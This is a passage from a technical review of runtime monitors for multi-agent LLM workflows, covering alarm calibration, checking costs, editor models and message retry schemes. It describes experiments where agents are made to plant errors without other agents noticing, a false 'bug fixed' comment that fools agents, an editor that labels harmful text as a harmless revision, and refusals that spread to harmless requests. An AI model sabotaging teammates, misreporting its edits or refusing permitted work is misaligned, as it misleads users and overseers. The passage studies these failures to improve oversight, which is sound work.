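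This limit holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from a particular sample may produce a false-alarm rate above it. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter guarantee by limiting the chance of drawing such a sample to δ. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a δ of 5%, its procedure would allow only four of the same 199 runs to trigger an alarm. The procedure also needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) good runs, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. With fewer than that, 59 in this example, the monitor never raises an alarm.

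Sadhuka and colleagues also use the whole history of scores. After each step, their method estimates how much more likely that history would be in a failing run than in a successful one. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares this method with that of Schirmer and colleagues, which it calls CRC Monitor, at an accepted false-alarm rate of 20%. Each caught about 80% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by a small Mistral model, and CRC Monitor raised the alarm slightly earlier. On conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful answers, CRC Monitor caught 32% of the harmful cases and the method of Sadhuka and colleagues caught 54%.

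Both methods apply the accepted false-alarm rate to a whole run. Applying it to each message would cause far more interruptions. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of good messages and the errors are independent, a run with 30 good messages has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a rate of about 0.17% per message. The guarantee also does not limit how many alarms follow the first. Once the monitor edits a message, the rest of the run no longer resembles the unedited runs used for calibration.

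Calibration also cannot make up for a poor score. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sets thresholds on separate calibration runs and measures how many failures a monitor catches, how early, and how many successful runs it flags. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), *PrefixGuard* showed that a score can rank failing runs well and still provide few useful first alarms at a low false-alarm rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports that a threshold set under one type of attack did not transfer reliably, with a violation rate of 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Developers should therefore recalibrate the threshold when they change a workflow's models, tools or tasks.

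A developer who worries more about missed faults can limit the miss rate instead. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, a low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate, especially for a model that was usually right. Even a well-calibrated trigger may not improve the workflow, because the correction may be worse than the original message.

### What checking costs

If a workflow sends *N* messages and a language-model judge takes *t*ⱼ seconds for each, checking all of them takes *N* × *t*ⱼ. A monitor can instead run a cheap check on every message, taking *t*꜀ seconds each, and send only a share *q* to the judge. The total is then

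*N* × (*t*꜀ + *q* × *t*ⱼ)

If the judge takes 2 seconds per message and the fast check takes 3 milliseconds, judging 1,000 messages takes 2,000 seconds. Running the fast check on every message and sending 15% of them to the judge takes 303 seconds. If the agents work one after another and wait for each verdict, this total is also the delay for the user. The same calculation gives the cost in money if prices replace the times.

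Sending fewer messages to the judge means missing more faults. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages are faulty and the judge recognises 80% of the faulty messages it reads. If it read all 1,000, it would catch 40. If it reads only 150, and 35 of those are faulty, it will catch 28. Even a perfect judge would miss the other 15 faulty messages, because it never receives them.

Lin and colleagues use a filter without a language model to decide when their supervisor steps in. However, a signal that takes little compute can be much weaker than one that takes more. Schirmer and colleagues compared a separate scoring model with the probabilities that the Mistral model assigned to its own words, which took almost no extra compute to collect. At a false-alarm rate of around 30%, the separate model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, compared with about half for the probabilities.

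### Checking while the workflow continues

A monitor can avoid most of the waiting by releasing each message immediately and checking it in the background. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as taking detection off the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long a run takes. Before a monitored agent starts, the system saves its state and instructions. The agent's output goes to the next agent and to a language-model judge at the same time. If the judge reports an error with enough confidence, the system returns to the saved state and reruns the agent, adding the faulty output and an explanation of the error to its prompt.

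In a workflow running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a monitor running on Llama-3.1-8B raised the average score on four benchmarks from 69.9% to 74.4%. A Qwen monitor raised it to 74.2%. In a workflow running on Llama, a Qwen monitor raised the average from 58.1% to 63.6%, while a Llama monitor raised it by less than half a point. This fits the idea that a model has trouble recognising its own mistakes, but Qwen is also the stronger model, which could explain part of the difference.

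Some of the improvement only recovered accuracy that the model lost in the unmonitored workflow. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% alone, 64.0% in the unmonitored workflow and 69.9% in the workflow with the Llama monitor.

The unmonitored workflow averaged 15.6 seconds on the arithmetic problems, and the workflow with the Llama monitor averaged 15.0. But Liang and colleagues had added an analysis step to the unmonitored workflow to match the monitor's computing load, so the comparison does not show that monitoring adds no time. With Qwen in both roles, the average rose to 22.7 seconds. They attribute this to redundant work by identical models, although competition for the same hardware could also slow the workflow.

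The expected delay per message shows when background checking is worthwhile. Let *f* be the share of messages that the judge flags and *t*ᵣ the time needed to run an agent again:

- If the workflow waits for each verdict, the delay is *t*ⱼ + *f* × *t*ᵣ.
- If it continues during the check, the delay is *f* × (*t*ⱼ + *t*ᵣ), because only flagged messages cause a restart.

With a 2-second judge, a 10-second agent and 5% of messages flagged, the delay averages 2.5 seconds per message if the workflow waits and 0.6 seconds if it continues. These formulas leave out repeat checks and any wait at the end of the run. Liang and colleagues note that the final answer still has to wait for outstanding verdicts. False alarms also do more harm when the workflow continues, because each one discards good work by later agents.

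When a verdict arrives late, the monitor has to repair more than the original message. Suppose the judge finds the error in line 6 after the reviewer has approved the function and the tester has started writing tests. Besides correcting the function, the monitor must withdraw the approval and the tests, restore both agents' conversation histories and remove anything they saved to shared memory based on the faulty code. In the system built by Liang and colleagues, the original run continues while the faulty step restarts, which wastes computing time. If the outdated run still has access to tools, it could also keep changing files after the restart.

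Restoring a saved state cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. A workflow can still get much of the benefit of background checking if it lets agents read and write without waiting but holds each irreversible tool call until the judge has cleared every message the call depends on.

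## Rewriting a response with a second model

Once a trigger fires, the most direct way to correct a response is to have the editor rewrite it. The quality of the rewrite depends partly on the editor's input and instructions.

### What the editor receives and returns

To write the replacement *m*′, an editor can use the task, the agent's role and the conversation so far, as well as the response *m*:

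*m*′ = *E*(*m*, task, role, history)

Without the task, the editor has only the name `overdrawn` to work from, and it may make the function check only the balance after the last transaction. For the list `[10, -25, 30]`, that version would return `False` because the balance ends at 15, even though it fell to −15 earlier. The role specifies what kind of message the agent should send, so the editor doesn't add tests to the coder's function. The history contains decisions the agents have already made, such as how to handle an empty list.

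An editor model's instructions affect how readily it changes a response. Huang and colleagues built the Inspector, an agent that corrects messages. Its prompt casts it as a police officer in a role play and includes a warning that "vicious agents" may be taking part, followed by the chat history and the latest response. The Inspector must rewrite the response if it contains deliberate errors. Otherwise it replies "safe" and the original goes through, so the same model decides whether to edit and does the editing. The code-review prompt in *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) has no option to leave the code unchanged. It calls for a "corrected and improved version", so even a correct function may come back rewritten. A fixed reply such as "safe" also lets the software release the original itself, whereas a model that has to copy out a long function may change it by accident.

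The editor's output should contain only the message. In transcripts that Chan and colleagues published, the editor often began with a sentence introducing a harmless and helpful revised response. Unless the software removes that sentence, the next agent treats it as part of the message.

### Aligner, a small model trained to correct

Chan and colleagues compare their editor to *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a separate model that reads a user's question and another model's answer, then writes a corrected answer. It needs no access to the other model's weights, so it also works with closed models. Ji and colleagues argue that improving an existing answer takes less capability than producing one, which would let a small model correct a much larger one.

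They trained it on sets of three texts: a question *x*, an original answer *y*ₒ and a corrected answer *y*꜀. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections, following principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged. Training minimises

−E[log μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*)]

Here μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) is the probability that the correcting model assigns to the corrected answer, given the question and the original answer. E is the average over the training data. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the corrected answers.

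Before this stage, Ji and colleagues trained the model on examples where the right output was the original answer, so it learned to copy before it learned to correct. This warm-up improved the final results. They also examined the trained model's internal activity and found that its early layers determine how much of the original to keep. They could shift the model from plain copying to heavy rewriting by strengthening or weakening one pattern in that activity. An editor that relies on a prompt has had no comparable training in leaving answers unchanged.

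Ji and colleagues tested Aligner, a corrector, in three sizes on 11 models. The seven-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on two sets of safety questions. The abstract's larger figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, matches the average on two other datasets, one for empathy and one for reasoning about dialogue. But the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat fell by 6.6% on one set of harmful questions, and all three sizes of Aligner lowered GPT-4's score on a test of truthfulness by between 0.2% and 1.2%. A small corrector may therefore be better at making a stronger model's answers safer than at correcting factual errors such as line 6.

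*Aligners* (2024) trains several correctors for different criteria and uses separate classifiers to guide them. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones. The answering model can then continue from the corrected text, so an early correction can improve the rest of the answer. This requires control over the model while it writes, which a wrapper that only receives finished replies does not have.

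### AgentMonitor's safety experiment

Chan and colleagues put an editor inside a team of agents, using general-purpose models. Their first team had an agent meant to be harmless, one meant to be helpful, and a summariser that combined their responses. The second team added a malicious agent instructed to give harmful and unhelpful responses. All the agents ran on u8B, the paper's name for an uncensored version of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that is more likely to answer harmful requests.

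The monitor rewrote every agent's response, including the summariser's, without a trigger to select them. The editor was either u8B itself or the standard Llama-3-8B, which has safety training. Chan and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three collections, BeaverTails, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, which contain requests that a safe model might have to refuse. A language-model judge then compared the team's final response with one from a single model:

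score = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A team with 40 wins, 50 losses and 10 draws would score −0.10. These are the scores against u8B working alone:

| Prompts and measure | No malicious agent | Malicious agent | Malicious agent, u8B editor | Malicious agent, Llama-3-8B editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.08 | 0.47 |
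| BeaverTails, helpfulness | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| AdvBench, harmlessness | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| AdvBench, helpfulness | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| MaliciousInstruct, harmlessness | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| MaliciousInstruct, helpfulness | −0.26 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

On BeaverTails, the u8B editor undid the malicious agent's effect on harmlessness, but on AdvBench it recovered less than a fifth of the loss. The Llama-3-8B editor made the responses much less harmful on all three sets, but helpfulness fell, most of all on MaliciousInstruct. Part of that fall comes from the scoring. The judge had instructions to ignore safety when rating helpfulness, so a refusal counts as unhelpful even when refusing is right.

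The abstract reports 6.2% less harmful content and 1.8% more helpful content. Those figures match the average change in score with the weaker editor, u8B, across three prompt sets and three comparison models. They are changes in wins minus losses, so they do not mean that 6.2% fewer responses were harmful. For the Llama-3-8B editor, the same calculation gives a 0.61 rise in harmlessness and a 0.08 fall in helpfulness.

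### Editing or substitution

The Llama-3-8B editor rewrote the summariser's response, so the user read text from a better aligned model than the one the agents used. The improvement might therefore come mostly from the change of model rather than from the editing.

Chan and colleagues also compared the edited team with the editor's model, Llama-3-8B, working alone. On BeaverTails and MaliciousInstruct, the model alone gave safer and more helpful responses than the team did with that model editing every message. The team scored −0.61 for harmlessness and −0.45 for helpfulness on BeaverTails, and −0.29 and −0.33 on MaliciousInstruct. On AdvBench the two were about equally harmless (−0.06), and the team was more helpful (0.41). The experiment shows that an editor can limit the damage when nobody can remove a malicious agent, but it does not show that editing is better than giving the task to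 the editor's model.

Ning and colleagues designed an experiment that separates these effects. One model writes a draft and another reviews it, and they measure the share of correct answers under four conditions:

- *x*₁: the first model answers alone.
- *x*₂: the second model revises the first model's draft.
- *x*₃: the second model answers alone, without seeing a draft.
- *x*₄: the second model gets the revision prompt with a dummy draft, which has the right format but no useful content.

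The gain from revision is then

*x*₂ − *x*₁ = (*x*₃ − *x*₁) + (*x*₄ − *x*₃) + (*x*₂ − *x*₄)

The difference *x*₃ − *x*₁ measures how much better the second model is at solving the problem itself. The difference *x*₄ − *x*₃ measures the effect of the revision prompt and the format, and *x*₂ − *x*₄ measures the effect of the draft's content.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions correctly, and revision by Gemini Flash raised this to 87.4%. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% alone. Of the 54.1-point gain, Gemini Flash solving the questions afresh accounts for 56.6 points and the prompt and format for 0.5, while the draft's content lowered the score by 3.0 points, which could be due to chance. Sending the questions straight to Gemini Flash would have been cheaper and at least as accurate.

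The results were different for code. On 1,054 programming problems, the revision prompt with a dummy draft beat answering alone by 25.9 points for one pair of models and 42.9 for the other. Replacing the dummy with a real draft from the weaker model made the results significantly worse. Ning and colleagues suggest that an empty function prompts the reviewer to write a complete program, while a weak draft leads it to keep poor structural choices. This would matter little for line 6, where the structure is sound and one word is wrong. But if the coder had chosen the wrong algorithm, an editor might fix details and keep the algorithm.

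These tests probably understate the value of the original message in a real workflow. The reviewer could work out everything in a multiple-choice draft for itself, but an agent's message may report the result of a database query or web search. An editor without those tools has to preserve such results because it cannot reproduce them.

### The Inspector and planted errors

Huang and colleagues tested the Inspector on teams with one faulty agent, which they created in two ways. In AutoTransform, a language model identifies an agent's task, lists ways to get it wrong without the other agents noticing, and rewrites the agent's profile to include them. AutoInject alters the agent's outgoing messages, much as a monitor does, without changing the agent. By default, it rewrites a fifth of the lines in every message so that they give wrong results. AutoInject offers closer control over the errors,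 because a faulty agent may not make the ones it was told to. When instructed in its profile to put syntax errors in 20% of lines, GPT-3.5 put them in 1.56% on average.

One of the teams, Self-collaboration, has an analyst, a coder and a tester, and the coder was the faulty agent. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5, a model far behind current ones. Each result is the percentage of 164 Python problems that the team solved. The Challenger changes every agent's profile so that the agent can question the messages it receives.

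| Faults | No added mechanism | Inspector | Challenger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 76.2 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| AutoTransform | 43.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| AutoInject | 40.9 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 73.8 |

The abstract says that the methods recovered up to 96.4% of the errors from faulty agents. This figure is the share of the lost performance that the Inspector and Challenger recovered together under AutoTransform:

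(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

The Inspector alone recovered 94.5% of the loss under AutoTransform and 75.9% under AutoInject. These are large gains, but the conditions favoured the Inspector because its prompt included a warning about saboteurs and these runs contained one, whereas a monitor on an ordinary workflow has no such warning.

The Inspector also saw the chat history, so it could have ignored the sabotaged code and solved the problem itself. The team would then have had a reliable coder again, and its score would have returned to about 76% even if the Inspector had no skill at editing. The experiment had no equivalent of the dummy draft to test for this.

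The results without planted faults are more relevant to everyday use. The Inspector changed the score by 0.2 points, less than one problem, which suggests it did little net harm, but the team still failed about 39 problems. In a two-agent team called Camel, the score without planted faults was 62.2% unaided and 61.0% with the Inspector. The lack of improvement may be partly due to the prompt, which was written for correcting deliberate errors, while the coder's mistakes were unintentional. The Inspector also ran on the same model as the coder.

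A workflow can recover from some errors without an editor. When AutoInject planted syntax errors instead of logic errors, Self-collaboration still solved 75.6% of the problems because the team runs its code through a compiler. An editor is more useful for code that runs but gives the wrong answer, such as `overdrawn`.

### How editors fail

An editor that shares the agents' model may also share their blind spots. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated two reasons why a model might leave an error uncorrected: it doesn't know better, or it knows better but doesn't use the knowledge. Tsui placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

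blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own response has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

This partly supports using editors, because an editor reads the coder's function as someone else's text, even if both agents run on the same model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies this idea by reviewing in a fresh session, although it does not measure the blind spot directly. But planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if they came from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is consistent with the Inspector's results, since it repaired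 sabotage but hardly affected the team's ordinary failures.

Using a different model for the editor should help, as the COCO results in the previous section suggest. Models trained to reason also correct themselves more readily. Just adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% in Tsui's tests, so a model that misses an error may still be able to correct it.

Editors can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Ning and colleagues describe a question that the weaker model had answered correctly, but the stronger one reasoned its way to a wrong answer. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, counted such cases when one model revised its answers after reading another's reasoning. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and spoiled one right answer, which raised its accuracy from 60.3%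 to 93.1%. Gemma-2's accuracy on networking questions fell from 90.8% to 89.8%. Phi-3 had started with more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to lose. Editors should likewise help less, and risk more, when the original model is usually right.

Safety training can also introduce errors. In one transcript from Chan and colleagues, the Llama-3-8B editor replaced an agent's response with a refusal that began "I cannot", and the summariser, which ran on the uncensored model, then refused as well. The editor had stopped a harmful response, but a refusal can spread the same way after a harmless request. If the editor mistook a bank's question about fraud for a request to commit it, every later agent might decline to help.

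Reassuring text can mislead an editor just as it misleads other agents. The false comment that a bug had been corrected, described in the first section, led agents in all six teams that Huang and colleagues studied to accept faulty code. Removing comments before the editor reads the code would keep such a comment from misleading it. Running the function on `[10, -25]` would also help, because comments don't affect the output.

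An editor can also add false reassurance. In another transcript, u8B labeled its output a harmless revision but repeated the malicious agent's text almost word for word. Elsewhere, it changed "illegally" to "legally" in advice about obtaining opioids without a prescription. Chan and colleagues consider the result slightly more acceptable, but the edit left the bad advice in place and made it less accurate.

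A visible error can also prompt a correction that fixes other errors. In one case from Huang and colleagues, AutoInject planted an error just below a mistake already in the code. Another agent noticed the planted error and asked for a correction, and the new version fixed both. If an editor had quietly removed the planted error, the agent might not have asked for a correction, and the original mistake could have remained.

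More context can prevent some bad edits, but it can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. *AgentAsk* (2025) adds a separate model that checks each message passed between agents and, if something is unclear, sends a short question to the agent best placed to answer. For `overdrawn`, the question could be whether a temporary negative balance counts. Getting an answer takes another model call and some time, but the editor then doesn't have to guess.

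### Corrections from a stronger model

The best recent evidence on model-written corrections comes from Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*. They studied local errors that do not by themselves decide a run's outcome, and found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs. To test corrections, they restored a run to the point of an error, replaced the faulty step with one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the original agent's role and context, and let the agents continue. As a control, they restarted each run from the same point with the original step. They used 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each team and benchmark.

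| Team and benchmark | Failed runs that then succeeded (control → corrected) | Successful runs that succeeded again (control → corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% → 47.2% | 98.0% → 91.7% |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% → 42.0% | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% → 35.8% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% → 51.0% | 82.0% → 78.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% → 49.4% | 89.3% → 90.5% |
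| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% → 7.6% | 36.7% → 40.4% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% → 5.8% | 40.2% → 39.2% |

Corrections rescued many more failed runs than the control in the first four rows. In the other three, the differences could be due to chance. The control matters most for MathChat on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, where restarting with the original step rescued 42.1% of the failed runs. Without the control, the correction would have appeared to rescue almost half of them.

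The gains in the first four rows are much larger than any the Inspector achieved on ordinary errors, but the editor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also stronger than the agents. Most of the teams ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model. The three largest gains were on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and Ning and colleagues found that a strong reviewer's gains on such questions come mainly from solving them again. Gemini may also have solved the questions itself and included the answers in its corrections. The gains were small or absent on GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus, where agents have to gather information over many steps and one corrected message cannot supply information they haven't found yet.

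The experiment also gave the editor a list of steps to correct, which a live monitor would not have. A language model had produced the list by reading each completed run and marking the errors.

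## Sending a response back or withholding it

A monitor can return a faulty response to the agent that wrote it, explain the fault and check the next attempt, rather than write the correction itself. If no attempt is good enough, the monitor can withhold the message, and later agents work without it. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDropoutV2*, built a monitor that does both. They released the paper in February 2026 and changed the method and results in a later version.

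### How AgentDropoutV2 handles a message

The monitor holds each agent's message before other agents receive it and compares it with a pool of known error patterns. Each pattern has a name, a definition of the error and a trigger condition, which describes the situations where the error tends to occur. A language-model judge does most of the work:

1. Retrieve. The judge sums up the message in keywords that cover the kind of problem and what the agent is trying to do. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, finds the patterns whose trigger conditions are most similar.
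2. Check. The judge compares the message with up to five patterns and gives a verdict and a reason for each.
3. Pass, return or withhold. If the message passes, the monitor releases it. If it fails, the monitor sends the reasons to the author, which writes a new version, and the process starts again from step 1. If the last permitted attempt also fails, the other agents receive nothing.

Let *p* be the share of patterns that the message does not violate. The monitor releases the message if

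*p* ≥ τ

In the February version τ was 1, so a single violation sent a message back. The revised version sets τ at 0.6, which allows two violations out of five. It also adds a step in which the judge selects at most five of the 20 retrieved patterns.

The judge's instructions favour approval. It must presume the message is right, and it may report a fault only if it can propose a specific correction that would change the final answer. It also has to write out the evidence, the correction and the effect on the answer before it gives a verdict, so in practice it has to solve part of the problem itself.

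Withholding too many messages could leave the team with nothing to work on. If fewer than γ messages remain, the system discards the run and starts again with fresh agents. In the revised version, the new run does not use the monitor.

### Mining patterns from failed runs

Wang and colleagues build the pool before the monitor goes into use. They run the workflow on training problems with known answers and keep the runs that end in a wrong answer. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 in the revised version, reads each agent's output along with the agent's role and the correct solution. It describes any errors as patterns that could apply to other problems. To remove duplicates, the system finds the 20 existing patterns most similar to each new one, and GPT-4.1-mini decides whether the new one adds anything.

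The mathematics pool has 2,000 patterns, mined from failures on 4,000 training problems, and the code pool has 2,545. Because the method uses only failed runs, it cannot directly check whether a pattern also describes steps common in correct answers.

The patterns used from the pool vary with the task. Wang and colleagues compared the ten used most on each benchmark. GSM8K and AQuA, two sets of fairly easy problems, shared six of the ten, while GSM8K and the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, shared only two.

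### One message and three attempts

An example from the February version shows the full process. The task is to find how many real values of *x* make √(120 − √*x*) an integer. The expression can equal any whole number from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different *x*, so the answer is 11.

The solver assumed that the integer had to be positive and answered 10. The judge checked five patterns and found three violations, all because the solver had left out zero. One of its suggestions was to allow any integer, including negative ones. The solver then counted the integers from −10 to 10 and answered 21. On the second check, the judge found two violations, because a square root cannot be negative, and told the solver to exclude negative values. The solver then answered 11, the judge found no violations, and the monitor released the message.

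The monitor thus caused the second wrong answer and then corrected it. Under the revised rule it would have released that answer, 21, which passed three of its five checks, exactly 60%. Two of those passes came from patterns about prime numbers and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which are irrelevant to the problem. A message is unlikely to violate an irrelevant pattern, so under a percentage rule such patterns make its release more likely. The selection step in the revised version should make this less common.

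Strictness has its own cost. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a good message on 5% of patterns, and that these errors are independent. With five patterns and no tolerance, the monitor returns a good message with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

If three violations are required, the probability is about 0.1%. But a message with a real fault that matches only one pattern would then almost always pass. The errors are probably not independent in practice, because one misreading can trigger several patterns at once.

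### Counting the extra model calls

The judge checks its five patterns in five separate calls. The prompt in the appendix has space for one pattern and asks for one verdict, and the pseudocode loops over the patterns. In the revised version, each round also needs one call to produce the keywords and one to select the patterns, which makes seven. Each retry adds a call to the author. If *R* is the number of retries, the extra calls for one message come to

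7(*R* + 1) + *R* = 8*R* + 7

Wang and colleagues set the limit at three, but it is unclear whether this means three retries or three attempts. Their worked examples stop after three attempts, or two retries, which adds 23 calls. Three retries would add 31. Without the selection step, the totals are 20 for two retries and 27 for three. These figures exclude the embedding model, which takes little compute, and any further calls the authoring agent makes while using tools.

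The agent team in these experiments could take up to six turns, so a run can need up to 186 extra calls. Even if all six messages pass the first time, the run needs 42. On GSM8K, 94.2% of messages passed the first time in the revised version, so most of the checking there went into approving messages. The five pattern checks can run in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the number of calls.

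### A headline gain that shrank

In the February version, Wang and colleagues report that the monitor raised the average score on nine mathematics benchmarks by 6.3 percentage points, from 48.95% to 55.25%, when the agents ran on Qwen3-8B. The gain was lower with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The average gives every benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. About three quarters of the summed gain came from AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, three sets of competition problems with 100 questions in total. Each correct answer adds 3.3 points to an AIME score or 2.5 points to the AMC23 score, so that part of the gain represents only about 13 to 17 additional correct answers.

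The revised version reports a smaller effect for Qwen3-8B. The score without the monitor rose to 50.86% and the score with it fell to 53.69%, so the gain is 2.83 points. The revised abstract gives a gain of 6.39 points because it compares the monitored team with a single agent, which scored 47.30%. The 6.39 points therefore include the benefit of using a team, which does not come from the monitor.

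The benchmark sizes allow a conversion from percentages to problems solved:

| Benchmark | Problems | Without monitor | With monitor | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 91.66% | 91.66% | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 78.00% | 79.60% | +8 |
| AQuA | 254 | 85.43% | 83.86% | −4 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 62.50% | 70.00% | +3 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 48.15% | 52.44% | +29 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 30.00% | 30.00% | 0 |
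| AIME25 | 30 | 20.00% | 26.67% | +2 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 100 | 26.00% | 32.00% | +6 |
| OlymMATH Hard | 100 | 16.00% | 17.00% | +1 |

The monitored team solved 45 more problems out of 3,048, a gain of 1.5 points if every problem counts equally. Five of those problems, on AMC23 and AIME25, account for more than half of the 2.83-point gain averaged across benchmarks. The 29 on OlympiadBench are better evidence because that set is much larger. In Wang and colleagues' results, the monitor made no difference on GSM8K and lowered the score on AQuA, although they state that it consistently improves on the unmonitored team even on simpler tasks.

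They also used the patterns mined from Qwen3-8B's failures to monitor a team running on the larger Qwen3-14B, and the team's average rose from 52.56% to 56.29%. Half of that gain came from five more correct answers on AIME24. Still, the result suggests an owner may not have to mine new patterns for every model.

On four code benchmarks, the average rose from 46.63% to 48.37%, with 21 more problems solved out of 983. The abstract's figure for code, 2.28 points, is again relative to a single agent. On two of the four benchmarks, HumanEval and CodeContests, the monitored team did no better than the single agent.

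The gains are more impressive when compared with other ways of using extra computation. When each agent reviewed and revised its own work, the mathematics average fell to 48.89%. Generating three candidates at each step and keeping the one a scoring model rated highest gave 51.94%. Wang and colleagues report that both methods used about as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the monitor.

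### What the retries and patterns contribute

Wang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the monitor one at a time. The scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because the method changed between them.

| Setting | February version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 48.95% | 50.86% |
| Full monitor | 55.25% | 53.69% |
| No retries, so a failed message is withheld at once | 50.61% | – |
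| Limit of two | – | 52.28% |
| Limit of four | 52.61% | 51.75% |
| Random patterns | 50.21% | 51.65% |
| One general check instead of the pool | – | 52.35% |
| No violations allowed | 55.25% (standard rule) | 52.31% |

In the February version, checking and withholding messages without retries raised the score by 1.66 points, and returning messages to the agents that wrote them added the other 4.64. Raising the retry limit from three to four lowered the score by 2.64 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that too many retries lead an agent to change things that were already right, which is plausible given that the solver went from 10 to 21.

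The general check tests only for a serious error in logic or calculation. It achieved about half of the revised version's gain without the pool, and it needs one call per round instead of seven. A message with two retries therefore takes five extra calls instead of 23. For many teams, the general check would be a better choice than building a pool of patterns.

The row for the strict rule comes closest to repeating the February experiment, and it shows a gain of 1.45 points instead of 6.30. But differences of one or two points between settings are hard to interpret because the agents' output varies from run to run, a single AIME problem moves the nine-benchmark average by 0.37 points, and the revised paper gives only one score for each setting, with no error bars.

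### Returning a response instead of rewriting it

To return `overdrawn` to the coder, the wrapper would call the coder's reply function again with an added note, such as "for `[10, -25]` the result should be `True`, but line 6 returns `False`". The coder then writes the correction itself. If the framework saves the new response as it normally does, the coder and the reviewer have the same function in their histories, whereas an editor's rewrite may leave the faulty version in the coder's history. The coder can also use resources that an outside editor lacks. For example, it can reopen a web page that it misread.

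When a monitor sends a response back, the coder may repeat actions from its first turn, such as saving a file or sending an email. Rewriting the response directly avoids this because it doesn't call the agent's tools. A coder that regenerates a whole function may also change lines that were already correct.

Whether the new version is better depends heavily on the reasons the monitor gives. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, tested this on 30 tasks that involved writing regular expressions, which are formulas for matching text. The agent solved 17% in a single attempt. With up to four turns, it solved 23% when the feedback reported only the error, 27% when it was given a general request to self-correct, and 90% when it was shown specific examples of text that its formula wrongly accepted or rejected. The examples came from a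 program that could check any formula against the right answer, and a monitor on a live workflow rarely has such a program. But a note that includes `[10, -25]` and the expected result would give the coder the same kind of help, as long as the monitor has worked out the result correctly.

*SecondChance* (2026) reports similar results for agents that resume work after a mistake. Across 12 models, telling an agent that it had made an error, or where the error was, hardly affected whether it corrected the error. A repair plan helped substantially. But even with a plan, the best model completed only 54% of recoveries, and six of the models completed fewer than 10%, on errors with a demonstrated fix from two sets of tool-use tasks. Some agents fixed the error and then undid the fix with a later action.

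How well an agent corrects its errors also depends on its training. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning each took one further action after each of the same 191 tool-call errors. The trained version corrected 41.4% of the errors and the base model 27.2%. A monitor that returns messages may therefore work well with one agent and poorly with another in the same role.

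The more detailed the feedback, the more returning a response resembles rewriting it. In an example from the revised version of *AgentDropoutV2*, the solver had to find the perimeter of a region around a regular nine-sided figure. It answered 18 + 7π because it used the wrong angle for the rounded corners. The judge first challenged a different assumption, which the solver had already rejected, and the solver repeated its answer. The judge then gave the correct angle and the corrected result, 18 + 2π, which the solver adopted in a message it still wrote itself.

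That knowledge did not come from a stronger model during the run, because the judge and the solver used the same small model, though some of it may have come indirectly from GPT-5.4, which wrote the patterns. Wang and colleagues did not test how well the judge would do if it solved the problems itself, so their results don't show how much of the value comes from returning a message and how much from a second attempt by another agent. Ning and colleagues examined the same question for rewriting with their dummy-draft experiment.

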